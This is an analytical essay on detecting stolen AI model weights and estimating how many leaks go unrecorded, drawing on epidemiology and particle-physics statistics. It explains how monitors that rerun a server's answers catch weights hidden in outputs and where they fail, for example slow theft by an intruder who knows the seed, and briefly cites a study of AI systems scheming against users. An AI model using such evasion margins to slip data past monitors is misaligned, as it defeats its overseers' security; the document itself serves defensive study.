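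### Screening millions of models

The same test can give near-certainty about one suspect and a weak lead about another, depending on how the investigator found them. Suppose a test recognises 90% of copies and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. An investigator has a single suspect and, because of other evidence, already considers it equally likely to be a copy or not. After a match, the probability that it is a copy is

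(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999

Now suppose the laboratory runs the test on all 2 million models on a hosting site, five of which are copies. It can expect to recognise 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 of the copies, but also to get 2,000,000 × 0.0001 = 200 false matches, so only about 2% of its matches (4.5 of 204.5) will be real. The test is as accurate as before, but unrelated models outnumber copies by 400,000 to one, so even a low error rate produces far more false matches than real ones.

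| False-positive rate | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1 in 22,000 | 91 | 5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 69% |

The first row corresponds to the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used, and the third to the ten-question test. The test by He and colleagues has a rate of 4.4%, which would produce nearly 90,000 false matches. He and colleagues say that accidental matches in large collections of models still need study.

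A laboratory can deal with 200 false matches by giving all the matching models a second test. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it would leave about four real copies and almost certainly no false ones. But two natural fingerprints might not be independent. If the leaked model comes from Qwen3-8B, both tests may match thousands of legitimate models that also come from it. Repeating the tests wouldn't remove those matches, so the second test has to look for something that only the leaked version has.

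Low false-positive rates are also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to test about 30,000 unrelated models without a false match. The studies described here used a few dozen models at most. For planted marks, developers can instead calculate the rate from the number of questions and possible answers, but the result is reliable only if the assumptions behind it are correct.

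### How many copies would ever be tested?

A test can recognise only the copies that somebody gives to it. The share of all copies that an investigator finds is therefore

share tested × detection rate

If investigators test 5% of copies with a test that has a 90% detection rate, they find 4.5% of all copies (0.05 × 0.9). A perfect test would raise this only to 5%, while testing twice as many copies with the original test would raise it to 9%. Most of the research described above improves the detection rate, which is already high for undisguised copies.

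The main obstacle to testing more models is access to them, not computing power. Zhang and colleagues' test takes about 38 seconds per model, so testing 2 million models would take about two and a half years on one chip, or about nine days on a hundred, plus the time to download and load the files. A hosting site could do that, but it holds only models that people chose to upload, and a spy or competitor has no reason to upload one. If the holder runs the weights on a private server, testers have no file to compare and no interface through which to ask the ten questions, so the chance of recognising that copy is zero however good the test is.

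## What signals could reveal a copy that nobody is looking for?

Investigators can run a fingerprint test only once they have a suspect model, so something else has to prompt the search. While a thief is still taking the weights, access records, network traffic or a decoy file can alert the developer. Once the copy is outside, the developer has to wait until its holder does something that others can see, or until someone who knows about it talks.

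### Unusual access to the weights

An access log is more useful if ordinary access is rare. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security measures describes a system of two-party control, in which an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary permission from a second person. A stolen password is then not enough, and there are fewer accesses to check. Suppose staff open weights files 1,000 times a day and monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of honest accesses. That makes ten false alarms a day, and people may soon stop reading them. If the approval rule cuts accesses to 50 a day, there is one false alarm every two days.

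The system is weakest against people with a good reason to open the file. Anthropic wrote that its security standard did not cover insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights, or state attackers who specifically target the company. These two groups are also the most likely to keep a copy secret.

A small research group can easily require a second person's approval, but it also needs someone to read the alerts, including at night. At Anthropic, 5.2% of employees worked on security or related tasks, which would be about half a person in a group of ten.

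### Unusual outgoing traffic

Limits on outgoing data can also raise an alarm, because unusually large transfers stand out and security software can block them. In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary, but expected them eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights out before anyone noticed. To introduce the limits, the company also had to learn how data normally left its systems, which it needs to know to recognise an unusual transfer.

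Traffic monitoring misses a file that leaves on a drive or from a customer's computer, and it detects small files poorly. A research group can set up a traffic alarm on a rented server, but its members may move files the size of a 72 MB add-on every day.

### Decoy files

Anthropic's measures include honeypots, which are decoys for intruders. A decoy might be a fake checkpoint with an attractive name. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so almost any access is suspicious.

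Suppose a folder contains ten real checkpoints and ten decoys that look the same. An intruder who copies one file at random has a 50% chance of triggering the alarm. For an intruder who copies three, the chance is

1 − (10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18) ≈ 0.89

or 89%, and copying the whole folder is certain to trigger it. But an employee who knows which checkpoint is real will never touch a decoy. Backup software can also cause false alarms by reading every file, and if the group tells the alarm to ignore the backup software, an intruder can steal the backup unnoticed.

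Decoys suit small groups because they cost almost nothing and nobody has to watch them. They can work even after someone has stolen the files. If a decoy contains a false password for an online service, the service can alert the group when somebody tries the password, though a careful thief won't try it.

### Checking a server's answers against a trusted rerun

A company that sells access to a model can't block all outgoing data, because its servers have to send answers to users. An intruder who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes that the company record each request and answer, and that a separate server it trusts rerun a random sample of them.

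The rerun is possible because the randomness in a model's answers is repeatable. The model gives every possible next token a score. In one common method, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. It generates these random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so a server with the same seed should pick the same tokens. The trusted server processes the whole recorded answer at once and computes which token it would have picked at each position. This is several times faster than generating the answer again, and one different token doesn't prevent the server from comparing the later ones.

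Honest reruns still differ slightly because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. AI chips round much more finely, but the order in which they add numbers depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the highest-scoring token.

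A single mismatched token between a server's answer and a rerun proves little. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest servers running four public models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed from the rerun, but because an answer often has hundreds of tokens, 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch.

The gap between the two highest totals is more informative. Roughly 10% to 40% of honest tokens differed from the rerun when the totals were almost tied, but fewer than 0.1% did when the gap was widest, so rounding is a much less likely explanation for a mismatch there.

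### Adding up the evidence

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine the evidence from many answers in a way that resembles a gambler's winnings. The monitor starts with a score of 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a gap above a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. The share of honest answers that contain such a mismatch is q, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor fixes before seeing the answer.

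Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. An answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the average score stays at 1. If an intruder raises the share of suspicious answers to 30%, the score typically passes 200 after about 35 answers.

The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. On an honest server, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. If the chance were 1%, a gambler who started with $1 and stopped at $200 would finish with at least $2 on average, but fair bets can't raise the average above $1. An ordinary test has no such cap. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 answers is 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%.

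In practice, the company has to estimate q. The researchers used 125 honest answers per model and chose a cautious upper estimate, accepting a further 0.5% risk that it was still too low. The total chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 1%. Nobody knows in advance which size of gap will be most revealing, so the monitor uses seven thresholds and averages their scores.

### How well does the rerun check work?

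The 2025 study *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calculated how much data an intruder could take without triggering the check. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was below 0.5% of the information in the answers, with a false-positive rate below 1%. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The study did not determine how a company should combine many slightly suspicious tokens into one alarm.

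Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested their solution to that problem on simulated streams of 250 answers. When the intruder couldn't see the seed, the monitor detected every theft, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An intruder who knows the seed can stay closer to the normal pattern. The table shows the share of streams in which the monitor raised an alarm against such an intruder, at the slowest and fastest rates of theft tested.

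| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Detected, seed unknown | Detected, seed known, slowest | Detected, seed known, fastest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last two models had more honest mismatches with wide gaps, which gave the intruder more cover. No honest stream triggered the alarm, but the 1,000 streams for each model all reused the same 250 answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials. The team also tried an alarm that went off at the first token in the 2025 study's most suspicious class. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams and missed every theft by an intruder without the seed. (The 2025 study had not recommended such a rule.)

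The thefts that the monitor missed were slow. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the fastest of them took about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a 16 GB model would require more than 4 trillion tokens of answers, and stealing a 72 MB add-on would require about 19 billion. A provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day would produce 19 billion tokens in about two hours, but a research server sending 10 million tokens a day would need five years.

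Both studies assume that the company can trust the rerun server and the records of what the main server sent. The 1% cap also requires that the company measured its untampered answers before any break-in, and that users keep sending similar requests to the same model on the same hardware. The check covers only data sent out in the model's answers.

Such checks also reveal faults, which gives large providers another reason to run them. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made answers worse for weeks before anyone detected it. A small group that uses its models internally may have hardly any outgoing answers to check, and if it has only one server, an intruder may control the rerun as well.

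### Watermarked text

Once a copy has left, the developer may be able to recognise text that it writes. A text watermark is a slight bias in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and others, differently in different contexts, and the model picks favoured tokens a little more often. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is favoured and a text of n tokens contains G favoured ones, *Signature filtering* (2026) gives the test as

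z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

A higher z is stronger evidence of a watermark. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives the example of 65 favoured tokens out of 100 when γ is one half. This gives a z of 3, which unmarked text would reach only once or twice in a thousand times. If 65% of 400 tokens are favoured, z is 6 and the chance is about one in a billion.

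The developer needs long texts to find a copy because it has to search through so much unrelated writing. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a search of 10 million posts would produce about 10,000 false matches. To expect only one false match, the developer would need a z-score of about 5.2, which takes roughly 300 tokens if 65% of them are favoured. Many posts are shorter than that, and others mix a model's words with a person's. *FissionGuard* (2026) handles such mixtures by calculating the evidence for each token separately and limiting the expected share of false discoveries.

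Many watermarks come from the software that picks the tokens, so a thief can avoid them by running the weights with different software. A watermark must be in the weights to help reveal a leak. *GaussMark* (2025) puts one in a single layer of the model. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) modifies the final layer, which produces the scores for the next token. In several tests, its method recognised over 99% of 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers allowed a more lenient rate of 1% in two harder tests. The method recognised 91% or 79% of texts, depending on the model, after another model had paraphrased them. It recognised only 70% of a marked Llama model's answers to instructions after the researchers trained the model further to follow instructions.

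This method would not help with many misaligned research models, because they are built on public weights such as Qwen3-8B. Its test compares the marked model with the unmarked original, which has to stay secret. The test also has no exact false-positive rate, because scores for unmarked text vary with the text's source.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace text to a model without a watermark. Models memorize the later parts of their training data slightly better, so the text they generate contains a faint trace of the order in which the developer shuffled the data. One version of the test takes less computation but needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in different orders.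 Kuditipudi and colleagues consider the first version infeasible for short posts, but suggest that it could estimate how much of a social media platform's text comes from a particular model.

All these tests need text that the developer can see, so they can't detect a stolen model that is used only in private. Even if a small group can plant a mark, it has no easy way to search the world's text for it and would need help from the platforms that hold that text.

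### Tips from insiders and the press

People can reveal a leak that has left no technical trace. Journalists exposed the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, and Google searched an engineer's network history only after learning about his company in China.

Suppose each person who knows about a leak independently has a 2% chance per year of telling someone who reports it. Over ten years, a secret that five people share has a 64% chance of coming out (1 − 0.98^50), but a secret that one person keeps has only an 18% chance. An intelligence agency chooses people who are good at keeping secrets, so its secrets would probably be much less likely to come out.

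If a small group publishes an address for tips, it can receive them as easily as a large company can, though its models attract less attention.

### Is there an equivalent of sewage sampling?

The Dutch sewage tests detected a symptomless poliovirus infection because the infected employee involuntarily shed virus for weeks into a sewer that the authorities already sampled. A stored copy of model weights gives off nothing that anyone could sample.

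| Signal | When it can raise an alarm | Can it reveal a copy that stays private? | Practical for a small group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access records | Before the copy leaves | Yes, if the access looks unusual | Partly |
| Decoy files | Mostly before the copy leaves | Yes, if the thief opens one | Yes |
| Outgoing traffic | As the copy leaves | Yes, if the transfer is large | Only for large files |
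| Rerun of answers | As the copy leaves | Yes, if the weights leave in answers | Rarely |
| Text watermark | After someone publishes the text | No | Only with a platform's help |
| Tips | At any time | Yes, if someone talks | Yes |

Monitoring data as it leaves the developer's systems is the closest equivalent to the sewage tests, because it runs routinely and can detect a theft that has harmed nobody. But it has to detect the theft while it is happening or soon afterwards, before the logs expire. The sewage tests had weeks to find the virus, whereas a thief may need only a few minutes to copy a small model.

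Routine searches outside the laboratory are also possible, but only in public places. In November 2026, malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malicious code, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. A similar scan could look for the fingerprints of leaked models without waiting for a complaint. Estimating what share of a platform's text a model wrote would be even more like sewage sampling, because both pool traces from many people. But both methods would miss someone who has a copy and posts neither the file nor the text it generates.

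## How should an estimate be corrected for leaks nobody saw?

Some copies will stay hidden even from a developer that uses every available signal, so an estimate of how often weights leak has to allow for them. The simplest correction divides the number of recorded leaks by the share of all leaks that get recorded. If four leaks are on record and about half of all leaks get recorded, there were probably about eight. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of that share, which can be very different for public and covert leaks.

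### A model of leaks and records

Calculating a leak rate requires a measure of the opportunity for leaks, called exposure (E). One unit of exposure could be a model-year, meaning one model kept for one year. A laboratory that keeps 20 models for five years has an exposure of 100 model-years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses similar denominators to convert counts of AI incidents into rates.

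Let λ be the average number of leaks per model-year and p the recorded share. The expected number of leaks is λE, and the expected number of records is λpE. If the record contains k leaks, the simple estimate of the rate is

λ ≈ k / (pE)

With four records, a recorded share of 0.5 and 100 model-years, that gives 4/50, or 0.08 leaks per model-year.

This model usually assumes that leaks happen independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events. If each leak also has the same independent chance p of being recorded, the number of recorded leaks follows a Poisson distribution too, with mean λpE.

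We can't tell a low leak rate from a low recorded share by the count alone, because the count depends on λ and p only through their product. Suppose one group of laboratories expects five leaks and records 80% of them, while another expects 100 leaks and records 4%. Both expect four records, and both have a 20% chance of recording exactly four. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after ten times the exposure both groups would expect 40 records.

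According to *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), it is extremely challenging to separate how often events happen from how often they are reported without further information about what causes the events or the under-reporting. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) ran into this problem when it collected public reports of AI systems scheming against their users or developers. It concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than its data suggested, but could not determine how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

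The extra information has to come from outside the count. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) applied the model to tuberculosis in Brazil. The World Health Organization had separately estimated that the authorities detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in three successive years. Under the model, those figures imply that tens of thousands of cases a year might have gone unreported. For leaks of weights, p would have to be estimated from something like planted test leaks or the overlap between independent lists.

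### Why one multiplier misleads

Dividing by p is the same as multiplying by 1/p. Epidemiologists who study food poisoning have learned not to look for one multiplier that covers all cases, and the same caution applies to leaks.

Hall, Yohannes and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, worked out what share of Australian infections reached the national record. A patient has to see a doctor, the doctor has to send a stool sample to a laboratory, and the laboratory has to identify the microbe and report it. For a *Salmonella* infection that lasts a day or two and causes no bleeding, the chance of all this happening is about

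0.10 × 0.07 × 0.98 × 1.00 ≈ 0.007

so one reported case represents roughly 143 infections. An infection that causes bleeding and lasts at least five days has a better than even chance of reaching the record, and its multiplier is only 1.8.

Hall and colleagues estimated that about 695 people had been infected for every 100 reported cases. Only about two of those 100 cases were of the mildest form of the illness, but that form accounted for an estimated 283 of the 695 infections. In the survey they used, 15 of 374 people with diarrhoea had given a stool sample, which implies a multiplier of about 25. Applying that single multiplier to all 100 cases would have given about 2,500 infections instead of 695.

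Leaks probably vary at least as much. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between an AI incident and a public database. For example, somebody has to recognise that AI caused the harm. Even if incidents had a 70% chance of passing each filter, only about 12% (0.7⁶) would reach the database. A covert leak fits the framework's description of an incident with a low chance of inclusion, since it leaves little or no institutional record and people have reasons not to disclose it.

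Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of public leaks and 10% of covert leaks are recorded, and that a record contains four public leaks and no covert ones. The simple estimate divides each count by the share recorded, which gives 4/0.95, or about 4.2, public leaks and 0/0.1, or zero, covert leaks. The covert estimate would still be zero if only one covert leak in a million were recorded, because multiplying a count of zero always gives zero.

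Pooling the two types doesn't solve the problem. The overall recorded share is an average weighted by the true number of leaks of each type, so calculating it requires the numbers we're trying to estimate. If there were four public and four covert leaks, the overall share would be (3.8 + 0.4)/8, or 53%. If there were four public and 30 covert leaks, it would be (3.8 + 3)/34, or 20%.

### What an empty record can rule out

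An empty record still contains some information, because a large number of covert leaks would probably have produced at least one record. Let μ be the expected number of covert records. Under the Poisson model, the chance of getting none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when

μ = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0

If μ were higher than 3.0, the chance of an empty record would be less than 1 in 20, so statisticians call 3.0 the 95% upper limit on μ. Particle physicists use the same limit when they search for a rare process and see nothing. The statistics review by the Particle Data Group (2026), an international collaboration that compiles particle physics results, gives 3.00 for zero events.

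Since μ is p times the expected number of covert leaks, the upper limit on that number is 3.0/p. If the recorded share p is 0.1, an empty record is compatible with up to 30 expected covert leaks. If p is 0.01, the limit rises to 300.

Neither number is a best guess. An empty record fits zero covert leaks better than 30, and the limit only marks the point beyond which an empty record becomes hard to explain. The limit also applies to the average number of leaks that a given rate would produce, which may differ a little from the number that happened. If exactly M covert leaks happened, the chance that all of them went unrecorded is 0.9^M, which first drops below 5% at 29 leaks, so the limit on the actual number is 28.

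Biologists who look for dead birds under wind turbines often have to interpret searches that found nothing. Scavengers remove some carcasses, and searchers overlook others. Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues (2014) explain in *Evidence of Absence software* that finding no carcasses is convincing evidence of few deaths only if the searchers would have found nearly all of the animals killed. If the search was poor, many animals may have died even though none were found.

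The figure of 3.0 also depends on leaks happening independently and at a steady rate. But one flaw in widely used software might expose ten laboratories in a month, after years without a leak. For counts that vary more than the Poisson model allows, Stoner and colleagues suggest the negative binomial distribution. In one version, which suits a rate that varies widely between periods, the chance of an empty record is 1/(1 + μ). That chance falls to 5% only when μ reaches 19, so the limit on covert leaks at a recorded share of 0.1 would be 190 instead of 30.

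### Combining the record with a prior estimate

People who use pathogen accidents to estimate how often models leak have a view of the rate before they look at any AI record. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining this view, called a prior, with new evidence.

A convenient prior for a rate is the gamma distribution, which has a shape a and a rate b. Its mean is a/b, and it behaves roughly like having already seen a leaks in b model-years with perfect detection. The prior gives each value of λ a weight proportional to

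λ^(a − 1) e^(−bλ)

and the chance of recording k leaks is proportional to

λ^k e^(−λpE)

Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a + k − 1) e^(−(b + pE)λ)

which is another gamma distribution. The shape has gone from a to a + k and the rate from b to b + pE, so the new mean is (a + k)/(b + pE). *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* (2016) uses this rule for counting experiments in physics, taking the exposure as one.

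The update multiplies the exposure, E, by p, the share of leaks that are recorded. A hundred model-years with a recorded share of 0.01 therefore count the same as one model-year with perfect detection. As p approaches zero, so does pE, and k, the number of recorded leaks, is almost certain to be zero, so the updated estimate approaches the prior.

Suppose the prior has a = 1 and b = 10, so its mean is one covert leak per ten model-years. The laboratories then go 100 model-years without recording one.

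| Recorded share | Model-years that count (pE) | Mean leaks per model-year | 95% upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.27 |
| 0 (prior only) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.30 |

If every leak were detected, a record of no leaks in 100 model-years would cut the estimated rate by more than 90%. If only 1% of leaks were recorded, the same record would cut it by only 9%. In the second case, if the prior came from biology, the final estimate would be almost entirely a biological accident rate, even though its author could truthfully say it took 100 model-years of AI experience into account. It would be wrong to cite the empty record as confirmation of the biological rate or as evidence against it.

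The choice of prior matters more when a smaller share of events is recorded. *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* (Huso, Dalthorp and Dail, 2015) examines this for searches that found no carcasses. The prior clearly affected the upper limits on fatalities when the chance of finding a carcass was below about 0.15, and it had little effect above about 0.45. These thresholds depend on the details of that problem, but a recorded share of 0.1 for covert leaks would be in the range where the prior matters.

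### When the recorded share is itself uncertain

So far p has been a known number. Suppose instead that an analyst thinks it equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. Dividing 1 by their average, 0.275, gives a multiplier of 3.6. But the multiplier is 20 if p is 0.05 and 2 if p is 0.5, which average to 11. The two results differ because a low recorded share raises the estimate much more than a high one reduces it.

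The figure of 11 also depends on the analyst's prior on λ. It is correct if that prior is proportional to 1/λ and doesn't depend on p. This prior treats each tenfold range as equally likely, so the rate is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. At least one leak must also be on record, because otherwise this prior doesn't produce a usable distribution.

Other priors change the answer, because the count then affects how likely each value of p is. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) compares three common priors for the equivalent problem in particle physics, where the uncertain quantity is the share of events that a detector picks up. Its formulas imply that a prior proportional to λ^(α − 1) multiplies the probability of each value of p by p^(−α). The table applies this to four recorded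 leaks.

| Prior on the leak rate | α | Probability that p is 0.05 | Mean estimate of all leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional to 1/λ | 0 | 50% | 44 |
| Proportional to 1/√λ | 0.5 | 76% | 71 |
| Flat | 1 | 91% | 92 |

Under a flat prior, a rate between 101 and 102 is as likely as one between 1 and 2, so most of the weight falls on very high rates. Four records are compatible with a very high rate only if the recorded share is low, which is why the flat prior favours a share of 0.05. This makes it a poor choice here, even though it looks neutral. However, Heinrich and colleagues found that the 1/λ prior fails completely when some of the recorded events may be false, and a developer without good logs may well report a theft that never happened.

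Averaging estimates can also mislead. With four records, the estimate is 8 leaks if p is 0.5 and 80 if p is 0.05. The mean of 44 is far from both, so it would be better to report the two estimates separately. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average of 1/p is infinite, because 1/p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Heinrich and colleagues found a similar problem with the flat prior, which gave an infinite upper limit when their evidence didn't exclude values near zero. An analyst who wants a finite answer has to justify a minimum value for p.

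### Leaks that come to light late

Some leaks are missing from today's record only because nobody has discovered them yet. Let the delay between a leak and its discovery have an exponential distribution with mean m, which means that an undiscovered leak is equally likely to come to light in any month, however old it is. If exposure was even over the last T years, the share of eventual discoveries that people have made by now is

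1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m))

If the mean delay and the record are both four years long, this is e^(−1), or 37%. People would already have found 63% of the discoverable leaks from the start of the period, but almost none of those from the last few weeks.

If exposure had grown, with the number of models doubling every year, most of the leaks would be recent, and people would have found only 23% of those they will eventually find, rather than 37%. But the record of a fixed period becomes more complete as time passes. In the example with even exposure, another four years would raise the share found from 37% to 77%.

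To correct for the delay, an analyst multiplies the share of leaks that will eventually be recorded by the fraction of those recorded so far. If 10% of covert leaks will eventually be recorded, but only 37% of those have been so far, the current recorded share is 0.1 × 0.37, or 0.037. When no leaks have been recorded, this correction raises the upper limit from 30 to 81.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrects for delayed reporting of AI incidents in general, where reports may come days to months after the events. It estimates how long reports usually take and uses this to fill in the most recent incident counts, a technique called nowcasting. For covert leaks, the distribution of delays is hard to know.

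### Why the known delays can't reveal what stays hidden

The delays seen in discovered leaks may understate how long leaks stay hidden, because the leaks still hidden are missing from the data. Even if every known leak came to light within a year, others could have stayed hidden for longer. Researchers faced the same problem early in the AIDS epidemic, when they wanted to know how long the disease took to develop after infection. Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, studied people who had caught the virus from blood transfusions. Nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected. The data included only those who had already developed AIDS, because doctors could then trace the infection to the date of the transfusion.

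Statisticians call such data right-truncated. Someone infected a year before the study ended could be included only if they developed the disease within that year, so short delays were overrepresented, as they are in any list of recent leaks.

Lagakos and colleagues corrected for the excess of short delays by working backwards in time, comparing delays only among cases old enough for the longer delay to have shown up. Suppose that, of the leaks at least two years old that were found within two years, 60% were found in the first year. Suppose also that, of the leaks at least four years old that were found within four years, half were found in the first two. Then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the leaks found within four years are found in the first year.

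But this result applies only to leaks discovered within four years. If the record goes back no further, it can't show how many leaks take longer to discover or are never discovered. As with the dwell times of computer break-ins, the known delays would look the same whether there were no other leaks or spies had taken another 990 copies without ever being found out.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, prove that the observed delays determine the delay distribution only up to an unknown constant, which is the share of all cases with delays short enough to appear in the data. In theory this share could be anything between 0 and 1.

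When analysts fit an exponential curve to the known delays, the figure it produces for longer delays comes from their choice of curve. Seaman and colleagues warn against trusting a curve because it fits well, since analysts can check the fit only over the range of delays they have observed. They also mention that there could be two groups with very different delays. Leaks could easily be like this, with enthusiasts who post a model within weeks and intelligence agencies that keep one for decades. Analysts could fit a curve to the first group that matches every known case and still learn nothing about the second.

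The 37% is therefore a share of the leaks that will eventually come to light, not of all leaks. To account for leaks that never come to light, the estimate also needs the share of all leaks that are eventually recorded, which is 10% in the example. That share has to be estimated from evidence other than the known delays.

### Does the correction let analysts choose the result?

Critics can fairly object that analysts who want a frightening or reassuring number will choose p, the recorded share, to produce it. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the limit on covert leaks from 30 to 300 without any new evidence. Stoner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work on tuberculosis, writing that a different prior for the reporting rate would probably have changed their results, and that a prior far from the truth would probably make the corrected counts inaccurate. But their prior put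 the reporting rate for a typical region between about 70% and 96%, so the multiplier could vary only from 1.04 to 1.4. The plausible range for covert leaks is much wider.

Leaving the count uncorrected amounts to setting p to 1. For covert leaks, that is the least plausible value, because it assumes that developers notice every secret copy and that somebody always makes the theft public. Reporting "no covert leaks" therefore requires a stronger assumption than reporting a range from 0 to 300.

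The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report the whole range of results that their data and credible assumptions allow. He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes", and he criticises analysts who choose assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. Weaker assumptions are ones more people can agree with, but they give wider ranges. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes applying his approach to databases of AI incidents, where the range widens as the assumed share of unreported incidents grows.

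A range can still be manipulated, since someone has to choose its ends. One safeguard is to choose them before looking at the count. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for similar corrections in medicine, notes that researchers have to specify such values in advance, usually from external sources, because they can't get them from the observed data.

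Another option is to start from the decision that the estimate will inform. Suppose a laboratory would tighten its security if covert leaks might exceed 0.2 per model-year. After 100 model-years with an empty record, the upper limit on the leak rate is 3.0/(100p), where p is the share of covert leaks that would reach the record. That limit is below 0.2 only if p is above 0.15. The laboratory therefore only has to decide whether it has good evidence that p is above 15%, without agreeing on an exact value. If it doesn't have that evidence, the empty record is no reason to leave security as it is.

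### Could the unseen leaks be harmless?

A high estimate of unseen leaks may also be less alarming than it looks, because nobody has noticed any damage from them. For infections, this is a good argument, because milder cases are less likely to be recorded.

The argument is weaker for weights, because the chance of noticing a leak depends mostly on publicity, not harm. Some covert leaks probably are harmless, such as a forgotten copy on a former employee's laptop. But a government that steals a model for offensive hacking will also keep quiet about it. Both kinds of leak are rarely recorded, so their absence from the record doesn't indicate which is more common.

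It is therefore better to estimate the number of leaks and the harm per leak separately, then multiply them for public and covert leaks in turn. The earlier example had an estimate of 4.2 public leaks and a limit of 30 covert ones. If the true number of covert leaks were near that limit, they would do more total harm than the public leaks unless the average covert leak did less than a seventh as much harm as the average public one. The difference could be that large, because thousands of people can misuse a public model, whereas a covert copy may have only one holder. But the harm from a covert leak depends on who the holder is and what the model can do, so the assumption that it is that small needs separate support.

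Multiplying the harm from known leaks by the same factor as the number of leaks would be a mistake. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which gives official American estimates of food poisoning, uses separate factors. For *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, it multiplies the number of confirmed illnesses by 52.8 to allow for missed diagnoses, but the number of hospital admissions and deaths by only 1.7. Using 52.8 for deaths would have made that estimate about 31 times too high.

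Multiplying the known harm by the same factor as the number of known leaks could overstate the total, because most unseen leaks may do little damage. It could also understate the total, because the victims of a stolen model often can't tell which model was involved, so the known harm may be incomplete. The correction therefore needs a separate estimate of the share of harm that gets recorded. A leaked model that nobody has connected with any damage may still have caused some.

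### What to report

A corrected estimate should give a range for each type of leak, together with the assumptions behind it. The table does this for the invented record of four public leaks and no covert ones. The range for public leaks uses the Particle Data Group's 95% lower and upper limits for four events, which are 1.37 and 9.15, and divides each by 0.95. (Four public leaks did happen, but the average over many similar periods could be lower.)

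| Type of leak | On record | Assumed recorded share | Expected number of leaks | Harm per leak depends mainly on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
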